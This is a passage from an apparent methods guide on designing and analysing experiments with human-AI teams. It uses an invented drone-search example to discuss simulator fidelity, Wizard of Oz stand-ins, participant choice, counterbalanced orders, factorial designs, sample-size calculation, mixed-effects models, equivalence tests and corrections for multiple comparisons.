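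The project should decide beforehand how large an error it can accept, which depends on how much the designs differ. An error of 10% is harmless if one design is twice as good as another, but not if they differ by 5%.

Analysts can then use the model to compare designs under a range of plausible assumptions. In this invented example, four drones each work for 90 seconds at a time, and the designs differ in how much attention a drone needs at each stop. The figures are the average number of drones working at any moment.

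| Design | Attention per stop | Operator notices at once | Notices after 30 seconds | Notices after 60 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator chooses areas | 30 seconds | 2.4 | 2.1 | 1.8 |
| Drones choose areas | 20 seconds | 2.9 | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| Operator draws every route | 60 seconds | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.3 |

The design in which operators draw every route does worst under all these assumptions, so the project can drop it with some confidence. Of the other two, the design in which the drones choose the areas is ahead if operators notice equally fast in both. But operators who choose the areas themselves may follow the drones more closely. If they notice at once and operators in the drones-choose design take 30 seconds, the two designs are about equal. If the latter take 60 seconds, the design in which operators choose is ahead. That delay can't be determined from the model, so it is one of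 the main things to measure when real operators try both designs in a simulator. Those trials also need to measure which design finds the walker sooner, because the number of working drones doesn't show whether they are searching the right places.

The design that the model ruled out is also worth a brief trial with two or three people. If they draw a route in 15 seconds instead of 60 and notice each drone immediately, that design would keep 3.2 drones working, more than either design the project kept.

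## Choosing the simulator, the participants and the stand-in for the autonomy

Simulated operators can cut a long list of designs to two or three, but the project then needs real people to work with the simulated system. The tester has to choose a simulator, participants, and a stand-in for any autonomy that nobody has built yet. Making all three as realistic as possible would be expensive and often pointless, because an unrealistic feature matters only if it would change the answer to the project's question.

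### Deciding what the simulator has to reproduce

Physical fidelity is how closely a simulator looks and handles like the real system. Psychological fidelity is how closely it reproduces the demands on people's attention, judgment and coordination. *CHAOPT*, by Bishop, Burgess and colleagues, defines psychological fidelity by whether the simulation produces the same cues and thought processes as the real task.

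A simulator can look like the real equipment without reproducing the demands of the job. A simulated ground station might have the same desk, radio and screens as the real one, but show a possible sighting of a walker every two minutes. Operators would never have to stay alert through half an hour of empty hillside, which may be the hardest part of the job. A laptop showing real search footage at a realistic pace would look less like the ground station but test their attention better.

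A tester can decide which features to include in four steps:

1. Write down the comparison the test has to make and the measure that will decide it.
2. List what operators see, know and do that could affect that measure. The interdependence table supplies much of this list.
3. For each feature of the real job, ask whether leaving it out would favour one design over another. If it would, keep it.
4. Have a few experienced operators try the simulator and point out anything they would do differently in real work.

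The table applies the third step to an illustrative question: does the intent display shorten the search when the drones choose the areas?

| Feature of the real search | Include it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| News about the walker by radio | Yes | It gives operators a reason to overrule a drone |
| Long stretches of empty video | Yes | Bored operators may stop looking at the display |
| Wind | Only as varying flight times | The operator notices only that a drone is late |
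| The real desk and chair | No | They affect both versions equally |

The third step relies on judgment, and the people making it may disagree. If they still disagree about an important feature, the experimenters can treat it as another factor and test the designs with and without it.

How realistic the simulator must be also depends on what the project wants to know. If the simulator leaves out something that slows every design by three minutes, the project can still pick the faster design. But the simulated search times will be three minutes too short, which matters if the project has to promise a rescue service that searches will take less than 20 minutes.

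### Four kinds of testbed

| Testbed | What the tester controls | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Simple cooperative game | Layout, pace and division of labour | The content of the job and its consequences |
| Escape room with several software agents | Number of agents and how long each works unaided | Capable robots and a natural view of them |
| Vehicle simulator running the real software | Terrain, events and failures | Physical danger, jolting and unforeseen hardware faults |
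| Full-scope control room | The plant's starting state and its faults | Large samples and identical events for every crew |

Bishop and colleagues built their testbed on Overcooked! 2, a version of the cooking game described earlier. Its kitchens catch fire or change shape during play, so players have to keep renegotiating who does what. People learn the game in minutes, which leaves time for several kitchens in a 50-minute session.

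In the pilot study, nine people each played with a skilled partner from the research team. The game's own score fell over the first three kitchens, but the kitchens also got harder. When the researchers divided each score by the game's target for experts, the teams did best in the third kitchen. Anyone using a commercial game needs this kind of correction, because its designers chose the scoring to entertain players.

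Bishop and colleagues conclude that the game has the psychological fidelity that research on teamwork needs. Their data can't support this, because they compared the game's kitchens only with one another, not with a real job. A game like this is suitable for studying how partners divide work under time pressure, but the drone project could not use it to choose an intent display.

*A Human Multi-Agent Teaming Testbed* (Perkins, Sevil and Johnson, 2025) describes an escape room designed to study how many agents one person can manage. The player sends simulated robots to find keys and open locks before time runs out. In the first version, the tester sets the robots' speed and so knows how long each will work unattended. Players can't watch all the robots continuously, and the software records the time they spend with each one. This gives clean measurements of neglect time and interaction time,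 but a real operator could usually glance across several machines.

The second version adds walls, moving obstacles and queues of commands. It's more realistic, but the measurements are less exact. If the player interrupts a robot, the software has to estimate how much longer the robot would have worked alone, assuming nothing would have blocked its path.

Perkins and colleagues published the code for both versions. Of the 17 earlier studies they assessed, only three used a simulation that appeared to be available and open source. Without a shared testbed, a second laboratory that gets a different result can't easily tell whether the difference came from the participants or the simulators.

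A software-in-the-loop simulator runs the machine's real software in a simulated world. The US Army's Wingman programme, in which soldiers in one vehicle control a second, uncrewed one, has such a simulator. If the software picks strange routes, participants will see them in the simulator without anyone having to script them. The weak point is the simulated sensors, which reproduce problems such as mud on a camera lens only if somebody has programmed them.

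A full-scope control room, like the one in the stuck-valve experiment, is the most realistic of the four testbeds. *Studying Control Room Operations on a Shoestring Budget*, which describes a simplified nuclear simulation called Rancor, explains that such simulators are expensive to build and maintain, and that licensed operators are expensive and have little time to spare. As a result, even large research organisations end up with small samples.

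The realism also makes experiments harder to control. An operator's actions change the state of the plant, so two crews may soon face different situations. Hughes, D'Agostino and colleagues (2023) met this problem in pilot tests of a digital simulator for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), described in *Systematic Human Performance Data Collection Using Nuclear Power Plant Simulator*. They disconnected the physics model and scripted the plant's behaviour. Every participant saw the same events, but a wrong action no longer worsened the plant's condition. That suits a study of how well people read gauges, but it rules out studying how they recover from their own mistakes.

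### Using a hidden person as the machine

In the Wizard of Oz method, a hidden person plays an autonomous system while participants believe they are working with software. A project can use it to try out behaviour that would take months to program, or to stage a failure at an exact moment. The drone project could have a colleague in the next room choose the drones' areas before anyone has written the software.

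The hidden person needs a script that covers what to do, what to communicate and when. One rule might be "when a drone finishes its area, send it to the nearest area that no drone has searched". The script also needs a rule for unexpected messages, such as replying that the drone didn't understand. Without one, the hidden person will use common sense, and participants will be working with a far more capable teammate than the project can build.

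The hidden person should also know only what the drones' software will know. If the software will have only the map, that person should see only the map, and shouldn't hear the radio news or know where the walker is. Someone who knows the walker's location might send a drone towards the right valley a little too often, even when trying to be fair.

People are also much slower than software at some things and much faster at others. The hidden colleague might need 15 seconds to compare flight times that a program would compare instantly, yet understand a badly worded message at once. Software can calculate the flight times and hold each reply until a set delay has passed. A second researcher can check the logs against the script. If the colleague followed it in 188 of 200 responses (invented figures), the tester should find out whether the 12 deviations were mostly in one condition.

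Participants must also believe that the person standing in for the autonomy is a machine. Bishop and colleagues put the hidden player in another room, altered the player's voice with an app, and kept the player out of participants' sight in every remote session. Only one of the nine participants played with the supposedly autonomous partner, so the pilot is poor evidence on whether the disguise works.

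To check whether participants believed the drones were autonomous, the tester can ask an open question after the last trial, such as "How do you think the drones chose their areas?" The tester should then ask directly whether they suspected that a person was controlling the drones, since asking this earlier would plant the suspicion. The project should decide in advance how to handle results from participants who guessed, and the simplest course is to report the results both with and without them. Because the method deceives people, it needs ethical approval and an explanation to participants afterwards.

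Even if participants never suspect that a hidden person is playing the autonomy, the experiment shows only how they respond to a machine that follows the script. In the synthetic-teammate experiments, the real software pilot sometimes stopped interacting with its crew altogether. A hidden person would never have done that unless someone had thought to put it in the script. Once the software exists, the project should use it to repeat at least the most important comparison.

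### A training experiment with a hidden pilot

Johnson, Demir and colleagues (2021) used the method in *The Impact of Training on Human–Autonomy Team Communications and Trust Calibration* to compare ways of training people to work with a software pilot. In each of 30 three-person teams, two participants served as navigator and photographer in the photography task from the synthetic-teammate experiments. The pilot was a confederate, someone working secretly for the researchers, who sat in another room. The researchers told participants that the pilot was a computer program with limited language.

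Ten teams received each kind of training:

- Standard training covered the controls, the roles and a 40-minute practice mission.
- Coordination training also encouraged participants to share essential information. During practice, the pilot waited only 20 seconds, instead of 60, before sending or requesting such information.
- Calibration training warned participants that the pilot was still in development and made mistakes. During practice it was slow to answer, and a researcher prompted them to send the message again.

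All the teams then flew the same five missions, and each of the last four contained two staged failures. In some failures, the pilot misunderstood messages, for example, or flew towards an enemy position while reporting that it was on course. In others, the equipment failed, such as when a display lost its data or the photographer could no longer send messages to the pilot. The hidden pilot was especially useful for staging the false course reports, because it would be hard to make real software produce them on cue.

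Teams with coordination training overcame pilot failures more often than teams with standard training (p = .024). They also volunteered more information relative to what they requested, and they were more efficient at the targets than the standard group. They were no better than the other teams at overcoming equipment failures, where the researchers had expected coordination training to help. Calibration training didn't improve performance, though the researchers had expected it to help with pilot failures. Participants who received it agreed more strongly at the end that they trusted the pilot, but a longer trust questionnaire showed no significant effect.

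Johnson and colleagues suggest that the pilot's prompt messages during practice influenced its teammates' behavior. They may be right, but those teams had also seen slides that encouraged them to share information. Separating the two effects would require one group with only the slides and another with only the prompt pilot. The efficiency result is also less certain than it looks, because the analysis used more than 900 observations of individual targets from only 30 teams.

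The measures Johnson and colleagues list include trust, workload and how humanlike the pilot seemed, but not whether participants believed the pilot was software. Disbelief would probably have been about equally common in all three groups, so it is unlikely to have biased the comparison of training methods much. It could have distorted the trust ratings themselves more, since people may be more or less forgiving of a person than of a program.

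### Students or professionals

Students are cheaper and easier to recruit than professionals, but they lack professionals' knowledge of the job. The NRC, which reviews the designs of American nuclear control rooms, wanted larger samples than it could get from operators. Hughes, D'Agostino and colleagues describe its two-step plan, in which researchers would first test students to find error-prone situations and sensitive measures, then repeat the important tests with operators or in full-scale simulators.

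The plan required a task as demanding for students as the real job is for operators. The researchers used only two control panels and shortened the labels to about seven characters, because the long codes that operators understand are meaningless to students. They also removed many of the instruments while keeping the same proportions of gauges, switches and lights. Watkins, Grasso and colleagues report a 43% cut in controls in *Effects of Automation Level and Task Demands on Workload, Performance, and Trust*.

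Participants did checking tasks (looking once at an instrument to confirm its state), detection tasks (watching a gauge for several minutes and reporting changes) and response tasks (finding a control and operating it). The researchers left out diagnosing the plant's condition and deciding what to do about it, because those tasks require knowledge that students don't have.

Lin, Matthews and colleagues (2022), in *Novices as Models of Expert Operators*, compared three groups from the programme:

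| Group | Number of people | Simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 71 | Digital panels on touchscreens |
| Former operators | 18 | Digital panels on touchscreens |
| Former operators | 30 | Full-size control room with hard-wired controls |

On the touchscreens, students and former operators didn't differ significantly in overall workload or on any of the six NASA Task Load Index scales. The reported measures of heart activity, brain activity and blood flow didn't differ significantly either. In the wider programme, detection was the most demanding task for both kinds of participant, but students reported more demand than the operators in judging positions, judging quantities and following the timing of what they saw.

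Lin and colleagues conclude that students can stand in for operators, at least for finding problems with workload, but the evidence is weaker than that suggests. With 71 people in one group and 18 in the other, the margin of error on a difference between them is about half a standard deviation. For ratings that vary as much as the operators' frustration ratings did, that is about 11 points out of 100, so the study could have missed a fairly large difference. To show that two groups are alike, researchers have to decide how large a difference would still be unimportant and then show that the real one is smaller.

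The ratings are also similar partly because the researchers simplified the job so that students would find it about as demanding as operators find theirs. The similarity therefore mostly shows that the simplification worked, not that students would handle the original panels as operators do.

Watkins and colleagues describe how the programme has since used its digital simulator to compare software that waits for the operator's approval with software that goes ahead unless the operator objects. The second kind sometimes sped up responses, but it didn't consistently lower workload and in some cases raised it. This is useful to know about simple, rule-based steps before taking up professionals' time, but it would be much riskier to assume the same result for a crew trying to work out what has gone wrong.

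A project can make this choice task by task. The tester goes through what the operator has to notice, interpret, decide and do, and marks where experience would change the outcome. In the drone search, students could show whether the intent display makes the drones' destinations easy to read, but not whether operators will use it to catch the drones' poor choices, because that depends on knowing where lost walkers tend to go.

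Professionals have drawbacks as participants too. They bring habits from the system they already use, and may do badly with a new one that they would like after a month. Lin and colleagues point out that a technology nobody uses yet has no experts to recruit. *The importance of assessing both expert and non-expert populations* argues for testing both groups, because without non-experts, researchers cannot separate the effects of long practice from those of the working environment. If a drone display helps students but not experienced searchers, it may only be supplying what the searchers already know.

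### Ranking designs and predicting real results

A simulator can rank designs correctly even if all its measurements are wrong. Researchers who validate driving simulators say a simulator has relative validity if the ranking is right, and absolute validity if the measured values are also right. For example, a simulator has relative validity for speed if drivers slow down for the same bends as on a real road, and absolute validity if they also drive at the same speeds.

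Suppose two versions of the drone search take 19 and 14 minutes in the simulator but 33 and 24 minutes over real hills (invented figures). The simulator results correctly show which version is faster. But if searches had to take less than 20 minutes, both versions would pass in the simulator and fail over real hills.

Hughes, Reinerman-Jones and colleagues (2023) offer some evidence on both properties in *Comparing Operator Workload and Performance Between Digitized and Analog Simulated Environments*. They compared 24 two-person crews of former operators. Nine crews used the touchscreens and 15 used the full-size control room, and all of them handled a version of the same emergency, a total loss of AC power.

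| Measure | Touchscreens | Full-size control room |
|---|---|---|
| Workload rated during the tasks | Highest in detection | Higher overall; highest in detection for only one of the two operator roles |
| Change in brain activity | Smallest in detection | Same pattern, but larger changes |
| Heart rate | Rose most in detection | No such pattern |
| Communications completed correctly | Fewest in detection | Fewest in checking |
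| Average requests to repeat an instruction | 6.1 | 2.0 |
| Average frustration (0 to 100) | 34.7 | 17.8 |

Some of the ranking carried over from one simulator to the other, but the values mostly didn't. A designer who relied on the touchscreen results would have been roughly right that detection is demanding, but would have overestimated frustration by a factor of two. Hughes and colleagues suggest that operators used to hard-wired controls may have found touchscreens annoying. They conclude that results from digital simulators apply to older control rooms only under certain conditions, which seems fair.

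Hughes and colleagues treat the brain measures as further evidence that detection was the hardest task, although detection produced the smallest increase in brainwave activity. They suggest that the small increase may reflect a loss of sustained attention. But if a larger increase would also have counted as a sign of high workload, the measure does little to confirm the difficulty ranking.

The differences may not all come from the simulators. The two simulators represented different plants, and the procedure had 48 steps on the touchscreens and 69 in the control room. One of the two control-room roles included only one detection step, which may be why detection didn't stand out there. The control-room operators were also almost ten years older on average, and they filled in the main workload questionnaire once at the end instead of after each kind of task. Another volume of NRC's *Research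 Information Letters*, from February 2026, compares hard panels with glass-top simulators.

The comparison has two larger gaps for a project choosing between designs. It ranked tasks rather than designs, and a ranking of tasks might carry over between simulators even if a ranking of designs doesn't. It also doesn't cover how accurately operators did the tasks, because performance was difficult to record in the full-size simulator. Both settings were simulators, so neither result shows what would happen in a working plant.

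The drone project can gather its own evidence about the simulator by repeating two of the simulated conditions in a few live flights. If the same version performs better by a similar margin, the simulator is probably good enough for choosing between similar designs. If the live searches take longer than the simulated ones, the project can correct its predictions and, as with the queueing model, check the correction on new flights.

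### When the AI changes after the test

A test result applies to the version of the system that people used. Developers often update an AI system between testing and release, and an update that improves the AI can make the human-AI team perform worse.

In this invented example, the drones' image software classifies 100 marked shapes. The tested version gets 15 wrong, all in deep shade. Operators have learned to check shaded images carefully and they correct 12 of the errors, so the team gets 85 + 12 = 97 right. The updated version gets only 8 wrong, but all are on open ground, where operators have stopped looking closely. They correct 1, so the team gets 92 + 1 = 93 right, 4 fewer than before, even though the software alone gets 7 more right. Operators would probably adapt in time, but the original test can't show how long that would take or how many walkers they would miss meanwhile.

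Software changes can also spoil a test that is still running. If the project tests one design in March and the other in April, and the software is updated at the end of March, the update is confounded with the difference between the designs. This risk is higher with a language model hosted by another company, which may change the model without changing its name. The tester should use a fixed, dated version where the company offers one, and mix the designs throughout the schedule so that an unnoticed change affects them all.

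For every session, the project should record:

- the exact version of each model and program, including the interface
- the instructions given to any language model, the tools it could use and its settings
- thresholds, maps and other data that affect the machine's choices
- the training materials and what participants were told about the system
- everything the machine received and produced, with times

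A checksum, a short code calculated from a file's contents, is an easy way to confirm that a file is the same one the participants used. If a hidden person played the part of the machine, that person's script also needs a version number.

After an update, the project can feed the recorded inputs to the new version and see which outputs change. Even if 990 of 1,000 area choices stay the same, the other 10 could do harm. They might all come from searches in which a drone was running out of battery. Replaying records also can't show what would have happened next, because a different choice would have put the drone and the operator in a different situation.

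It therefore makes sense to agree before release which changes require new sessions with people. A faster way of storing maps probably doesn't require them if the replay matches and the timing stays the same. New sessions are needed if an update changes what the operator sees, when the drones act without approval, or where the software makes mistakes, even when the software scores better on its own.

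## Assigning conditions, setting sample size and analysing the data

Once a simulator is ready and operators are available, the experimenters have to decide which designs each operator tries, in what order and how many times. They should also choose the analysis at this point, because the number of operators they need depends on it.

### Whether each person should try every design

When every operator tries every design, differences in skill largely cancel out, so the project needs far fewer people. List (2025), in *The Experimentalist Looks Within*, expresses this in terms of variance, the square of the standard deviation:

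variance of the difference = variance under design 1 + variance under design 2 − 2 × covariance

The covariance is high when operators who do well under one design also do well under the other. Suppose search times have a standard deviation of 5 minutes under each design, and operators' times under the two designs have a correlation of 0.6 (invented figures). The covariance is 0.6 × 5 × 5 = 15, so the variance of the difference is 25 + 25 − 30 = 20. If each operator tries only one design, the covariance is zero and the variance is 50. The project would need about 40 operators who each try both designs, or about 200 who each try one, to have an 80% chance of detecting a 2-minute difference.

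List points out that this advantage depends on everyone completing every condition, performance not drifting over time for other reasons, and one condition not affecting behaviour in another. The last assumption is usually the hardest to meet. In an experiment that List describes, people judged a car salesman's lie that cost the buyer either $250 or $1,000. Among people who saw only one version, 36% called the $250 lie very unfair, compared with 18% of those who saw both.

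Ratings of drone designs could shift in the same way, since an operator who has used the intent display may judge the plain version more harshly. The harsher rating isn't necessarily wrong because, as Greenwald (1976) notes in *Within-Subjects Designs*, seeing only one treatment is also a context. If real operators will know both versions, ratings from people who tried both are probably more useful.

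Trust also carries over from one condition to the next. In *Dynamic Human Trust Modeling of Autonomous Agents With Varying Capability and Strategy* (2024), people searched a grid with several autonomous partners of differing ability, and predicting their trust required knowing which partners they had worked with before. In *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, the automation's initial reliability affected trust, but trust did not follow later changes in reliability. An operator who starts with the worst design may therefore distrust a better one.

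The surprise of a first failure is even harder to preserve. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010), in *Misuse of automation*, had 88 engineering students supervise a simulated spacecraft life-support system with an aid that diagnosed faults. When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis at the end of the session, 9 of the 44 students who had never seen it fail followed the wrong advice (20%), compared with 2 of the 44 who had experienced one earlier failure (5%). Only 11 students made the error, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but a test in which operators have already seen failures could badly underestimate how often the first one misleads them. Reichenbach and colleagues also told everyone to expect five half-hour blocks and ended every session sooner, so nobody knew which block would be the last.

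Each operator should normally try every design when the experiment measures routine performance. Each should work with only one design when the experiment examines first failures or how trust develops over weeks, or when habits learned under one design would interfere with using another. An experiment can also combine the two arrangements, as Li and colleagues did when each person played the cooking game with all three programs but in only one kitchen layout.

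### A balanced order for four designs

Operators who try all four drone designs need to do so in different orders, or practice will favour whichever comes last. Call the designs A (operator chooses, no display), B (operator chooses, display), C (drones choose, no display) and D (drones choose, display). Penn State's *Definitions with a Crossover Design* gives this set of orders for four conditions:

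| Group of operators | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C | D |
| 2 | B | D | A | C |
| 3 | C | A | D | B |
| 4 | D | C | B | A |

Each design appears once in every position and immediately follows each of the others exactly once. A simple rotation (ABCD, BCDA, CDAB, DABC) also puts each design in every position, but B follows A in three of the four orders, so any effect A leaves behind would fall mostly on B. The number of operators should be a multiple of four. According to the University of Waterloo's *Balanced Latin Square Generator*, with an odd number of designs each design has to follow every other one twice, which takes twice as many orders as designs.

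Balancing the order spreads carry-over evenly, but it can't remove carry-over that works in only one direction. Suppose searches with drones that choose their own areas take 22 minutes without the display and 14 with it. Operators who have already used the display know which poor choices to look for, so they take only 19 minutes without it. If half the operators start with each version, the average without the display is 20.5 minutes, and the measured saving is 6.5 minutes instead of 8. Comparing only the operators' first searches would give the right answer, but it would discard half the data, and differences in skill between operators would affect the comparison again.

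Each balanced order ends with a different design, so the tester can add one more search in that design and stage an unexpected failure in it. Every design then gets the same number of first failures, and the failure doesn't affect the earlier searches. Foyle and Hooey (2003), in *Improving Evaluation and System Design Through the Use of Off-Nominal Testing*, recommend saving the most disruptive failure for the final trial. In one of their aircraft simulations, the captain's display showed a wrong route that the first officer couldn't see, and one first officer sharply told the captain to communicate more. Any later trials would have measured a crew that had just argued. Milder failures can come earlier, as long as 80% to 90% of trials are normal and participants don't start looking for faults.

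Foyle and Hooey acknowledge that a final trial gives only one observation per person, often too few to compare designs. If 20% of operators miss the failure under one design and 50% under another, the drone project would need about 39 operators per design for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A group of 24 would provide only six per design.

### A factorial design for the drone search

A factorial design tests every combination of the factors. The drone project has three factors with two settings each: who chooses the next area, whether the display is on, and whether a failure occurs. That makes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations, or cells. The failure has to be possible in all of them, so this example uses the faulty position sensor, which makes the map wrong. The average search times, in minutes, are invented.

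| Who chooses | Display | No failure | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Off | 20 | 26 |
| Operator | On | 19 | 25 |
| Drones | Off | 22 | 38 |
| Drones | On | 14 | 30 |

The failure adds 6 minutes when the operator chooses and 16 when the drones do. The 10-minute difference is the interaction between automation and failure. The routine-failure trade-off predicts this interaction, and measuring it is the project's top priority. The display saves an average of 4.5 minutes across the two ways of choosing, with or without a failure.

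To save time, the project might run only half of the cells, a half-fraction. The usual choice keeps each setting of each factor in two of the four cells:

| Who chooses | Display | Failure | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drones | Off | No | 22 |
| Operator | On | No | 19 |
| Operator | Off | Yes | 26 |
| Drones | On | Yes | 30 |

In the half-fraction, the average is (19 + 30) ÷ 2 = 24.5 minutes with the display and (22 + 26) ÷ 2 = 24 without it, so the display seems to add half a minute. The full table shows that it saves 4.5 minutes. The error arises because the half-fraction includes the display only when the drones choose and a failure occurs, or when neither happens. In the full table, those combinations take 5 minutes longer on average than the other combinations of chooser and failure, whether the display is on or off. The half-fraction adds this difference to the display's effect,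 giving −4.5 + 5 = 0.5 minutes.

The other four cells would give the difference between the two effects, so the display would seem to save 9.5 minutes. Testing more operators wouldn't separate the effects in either half-fraction, because each provides only one number from which to estimate both.

Testing only a fraction of the versions works well for screening many features when the interactions are probably small. For example, a well-chosen 16 of the 64 versions from the interdependence table can separate each feature's own effect from every interaction between two features. A fraction is a poor choice when the experiment is meant to study an interaction.

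The experiment can cover all eight cells without every operator working in all of them. Each operator can complete the four searches without a failure, then one with a failure, as described above. The failure always comes last, so practice will hide part of the failure's effect on performance. If practice helps equally under every design, it won't distort the comparison of that effect between designs.

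### How many participants

A sample-size calculation starts with the smallest difference worth detecting and the amount of random variation. For two designs that everyone tries, the number of people needed is roughly

(1.96 + 0.84)² × variance of the difference ÷ (difference sought)²

The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level, and the 0.84 to 80% power.

For a realistic example, Johnson and colleagues reported a 160-second variation between runs in the Blocks World for Teams experiment. Suppose this is the standard deviation of a run, and the tester wants to detect the 30 seconds that duplicated work might add. The variance of the difference between two runs is then 2 × 160² = 51,200. Detecting the difference takes about 7.85 × 51,200 ÷ 900 ≈ 447 people, or about 450 with a small correction for estimating the variation from the data. If everyone plays four runs under each design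 and the tester averages them, the variance falls to a quarter and about 112 people are enough.

On the same assumptions, the experiment, with 24 participants, had about a 10% chance of detecting a 30-second difference. The difference had to be about 135 seconds for that chance to reach 80%. The non-significant result for completion time is therefore almost no evidence that the designs were equally fast.

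The calculation depends on several assumptions:

- The 160 seconds is the standard deviation of one person's runs around that person's own average. Johnson and colleagues don't specify which measure of variation they used. If the figure also includes differences in skill between people, the comparison needs fewer participants.
- The difference is the same for everyone. If it varies between people with a standard deviation of 60 seconds, the numbers rise to about 480 and 143. Extra runs help less in this case because they can't average out real differences between people.
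- The runs are independent, the orders are balanced and nobody drops out.
- The tester compares only two designs. The experiment's four treatments would make six pairs.

Averaging four runs reduces recruitment but not simulator time, since 450 people with two runs each and 112 with eight each both come to about 900 runs. Reducing the variation may take less effort. The rooms in Blocks World held a random assortment of blocks, so some of the 160 seconds was probably due to chance. Using the same set of layouts under every treatment would remove some of this chance variation, and halving the standard deviation would cut the sample to a quarter. The tester could also measure duplicated work directly, since it varies for fewer reasons than total time does.

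The sample should be large enough to detect the smallest difference that would change the project's decision. Researchers who don't have that figure often borrow or assume an effect size. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) assumed a difference of 0.35 standard deviations between separate groups because the phenomenon was new and there was no good estimate of its size. Detecting that difference required 130 people per group, and the target was set at 150 to allow for technical problems.

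For experiments with repeated runs or several factors, simulation is a more reliable way to set sample size than a formula. The tester generates artificial data with the assumed effect and variation, runs the planned analysis on them, repeats this perhaps 1,000 times and counts how often the effect is significant. *Grounding and Communication Effort in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026) used both methods. The formula gave 27 participants and the simulation 28, and the researchers recruited 32. The agreement suggests that the arithmetic was correct, but it doesn't show that the effect size, which came from related work, was right for this experiment.

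Detecting an interaction between two factors takes four times as many people as detecting an average effect of the same size, because the standard error of the interaction, measured in minutes, is twice that of a factor's average effect. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) used two factors, with 450 people in each of four groups. In its simulations, the power was 100% for each factor's average effect and 90% for their interaction.

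### Teams, repeated runs and scenarios

The drone team has only one person, so it makes no difference whether the analysis counts operators or teams. It would matter if two operators shared a ground station. Twenty pairs would produce only 20 search times, and entering each time once per person would raise the rate of false positives from 5% to about 17%. Nijstad, Homan and colleagues (2025), in *Data Aggregation in Team Research*, advise analysing team outcomes, such as search time, at the level of the team. Each person has their own workload, so the tester can analyse individual ratings, but the analysis has to account for who worked with whom.

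Partners' ratings tend to be alike because they went through the same search. The intraclass correlation measures this similarity. If it is 0.5, 40 people in pairs provide about as much information as 40 ÷ (1 + 0.5) ≈ 27 people working separately.

Kenny (2024), in *Unit of Analysis*, accepts treating people as independent if the intraclass correlation is essentially zero. But in a small experiment, an estimate near zero may just be imprecise, so it's safer to keep the teams in the analysis. Kenny also recommends considering what the researcher assigned to each condition. If the project gives one design to each rescue station, the station is usually the right unit of analysis, however many operators work there.

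Mixed-effects models handle these groupings without reducing everything to averages. For the drone search, one could be:

search time = overall average + effect of the design + operator's usual speed + operator's own response to the design + difficulty of the scenario + remaining variation

The effect of the design is a fixed effect, a quantity the project team wants to estimate. Operators and scenarios are random effects because they represent larger populations and the team mainly needs to know how much they vary. If operators work in pairs, the model also includes a random effect for the pair.

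Models without a term for each operator's own response to the design are easier to fit, but they can produce too many false positives. *Multilevel analysis quantifies variation in the experimental effect* found that this happens when an effect varies between groups of observations, even if the ignored variation is small. Here, each operator's runs form such a group. Without the term, running the same ten operators 50 times each would seem to give very precise results, although they would still show how only ten people respond.

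Scenarios raise the same problem, and testers overlook it more often. Suppose the display's saving varies between search scenarios with a standard deviation of 4 minutes. With four scenarios, the average saving has a standard error of at least 4 ÷ √4 = 2 minutes, even with a thousand operators. Sixteen scenarios would lower this minimum to 1 minute. The model can include this variation too, but three or four scenarios are too few to estimate it well. In that case the tester should limit the conclusion to the scenarios tested.

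### Showing that two designs perform alike

Researchers can also run a sample-size calculation in reverse, to find the smallest effect that a study with a given number of participants could detect. *Bloom* (2025), a study of AI support for changing behaviour, did this for its 54 participants. With 80% power, it could detect changes within people of at least 0.39 standard deviations, but differences between its two groups had to be at least 0.78 standard deviations.

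For the eight crews in the nuclear simulator study, the smallest detectable difference between two versions is about 1.16 standard deviations of the crews' difference scores, assuming one score per crew and version. If that standard deviation were 60 seconds (an invented figure), the study could have missed a one-minute delay. More scenarios per crew would make each score more precise, but the study would still have only eight crews. Wickens and colleagues argue that researchers who claim there is no effect should have enough power to detect one and should report that power.

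An equivalence test addresses a claim of no difference more directly. The tester first chooses the largest difference that would still be unimportant, then runs two tests, one in each direction, to check whether the real difference is smaller. If each test uses the 5% level, the designs count as equivalent when the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lies inside the chosen limits.

Suppose the project wants to remove the display from the design in which the operator chooses, and the rescue service considers differences of up to 3 minutes unimportant. In each of these invented experiments, the display saves 1 minute on average, with a standard deviation of 4 minutes across operators.

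| Operators | Ordinary test | 90% confidence interval for the saving | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | p = .50 | −1.7 to 3.7 minutes | Undecided |
| 36 | p = .14 | −0.1 to 2.1 minutes | Alike within 3 minutes |
| 100 | p = .01 | 0.3 to 1.7 minutes | Different, but by less than 3 minutes |

The ordinary test shows no statistically significant difference with either 8 or 36 operators, but only the result from 36 supports the claim that the display makes no important difference. With 100 operators, the difference is statistically significant but still too small to matter. If the project team only needs to know whether removing the display makes searches slower, it only needs to test in that direction.

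The people who will use the system have to set the limits before the results are known. Otherwise a tester can choose limits just wide enough to pass.

Researchers can easily mistake a non-significant result for evidence of no effect, as Zhu and colleagues (2026) do in *Choose Your Agent*. Each of 81 participants played three negotiation games, and average scores were 0.556, 0.557 and 0.611 in the order played. The rise from the second game to the third was not significant (p = .068), and Zhu and colleagues concluded that their balanced orders had effectively mitigated ordering biases. But the 90% confidence interval for that rise runs from about 0.005 to 0.10, so people may have improved by as much as 18%. Balancing does protect the comparison between the AI tools in these games, because it spreads practice effects evenly across the tools, but it does not prevent those effects.

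### Several outcomes and hypotheses stated in advance

Testing many outcomes makes a false positive more likely. If the designs don't differ and the project tests ten independent outcomes at the 5% level, the chance of at least one significant result is about 40% (1 − 0.95¹⁰).

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold, usually 0.05, by the number of tests. He et al. planned to test four hypotheses in their experiment on editing an AI agent's plans, so they set the threshold at 0.0125 and calculated that they needed 244 people. A similar calculation with a threshold of 0.05 gives about 180.

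Holm's method gives the same protection and loses less power. The tester sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05 ÷ 4, the next with 0.05 ÷ 3, and so on, stopping at the first that fails. Suppose the drone project gets these results:

| Outcome | p-value | Holm threshold | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search time | .010 | .0125 | Yes |
| Workload | .015 | .0167 | Yes |
| Situation awareness | .030 | .025 | No |
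| Wasted call-outs | .200 | Not tested | No |

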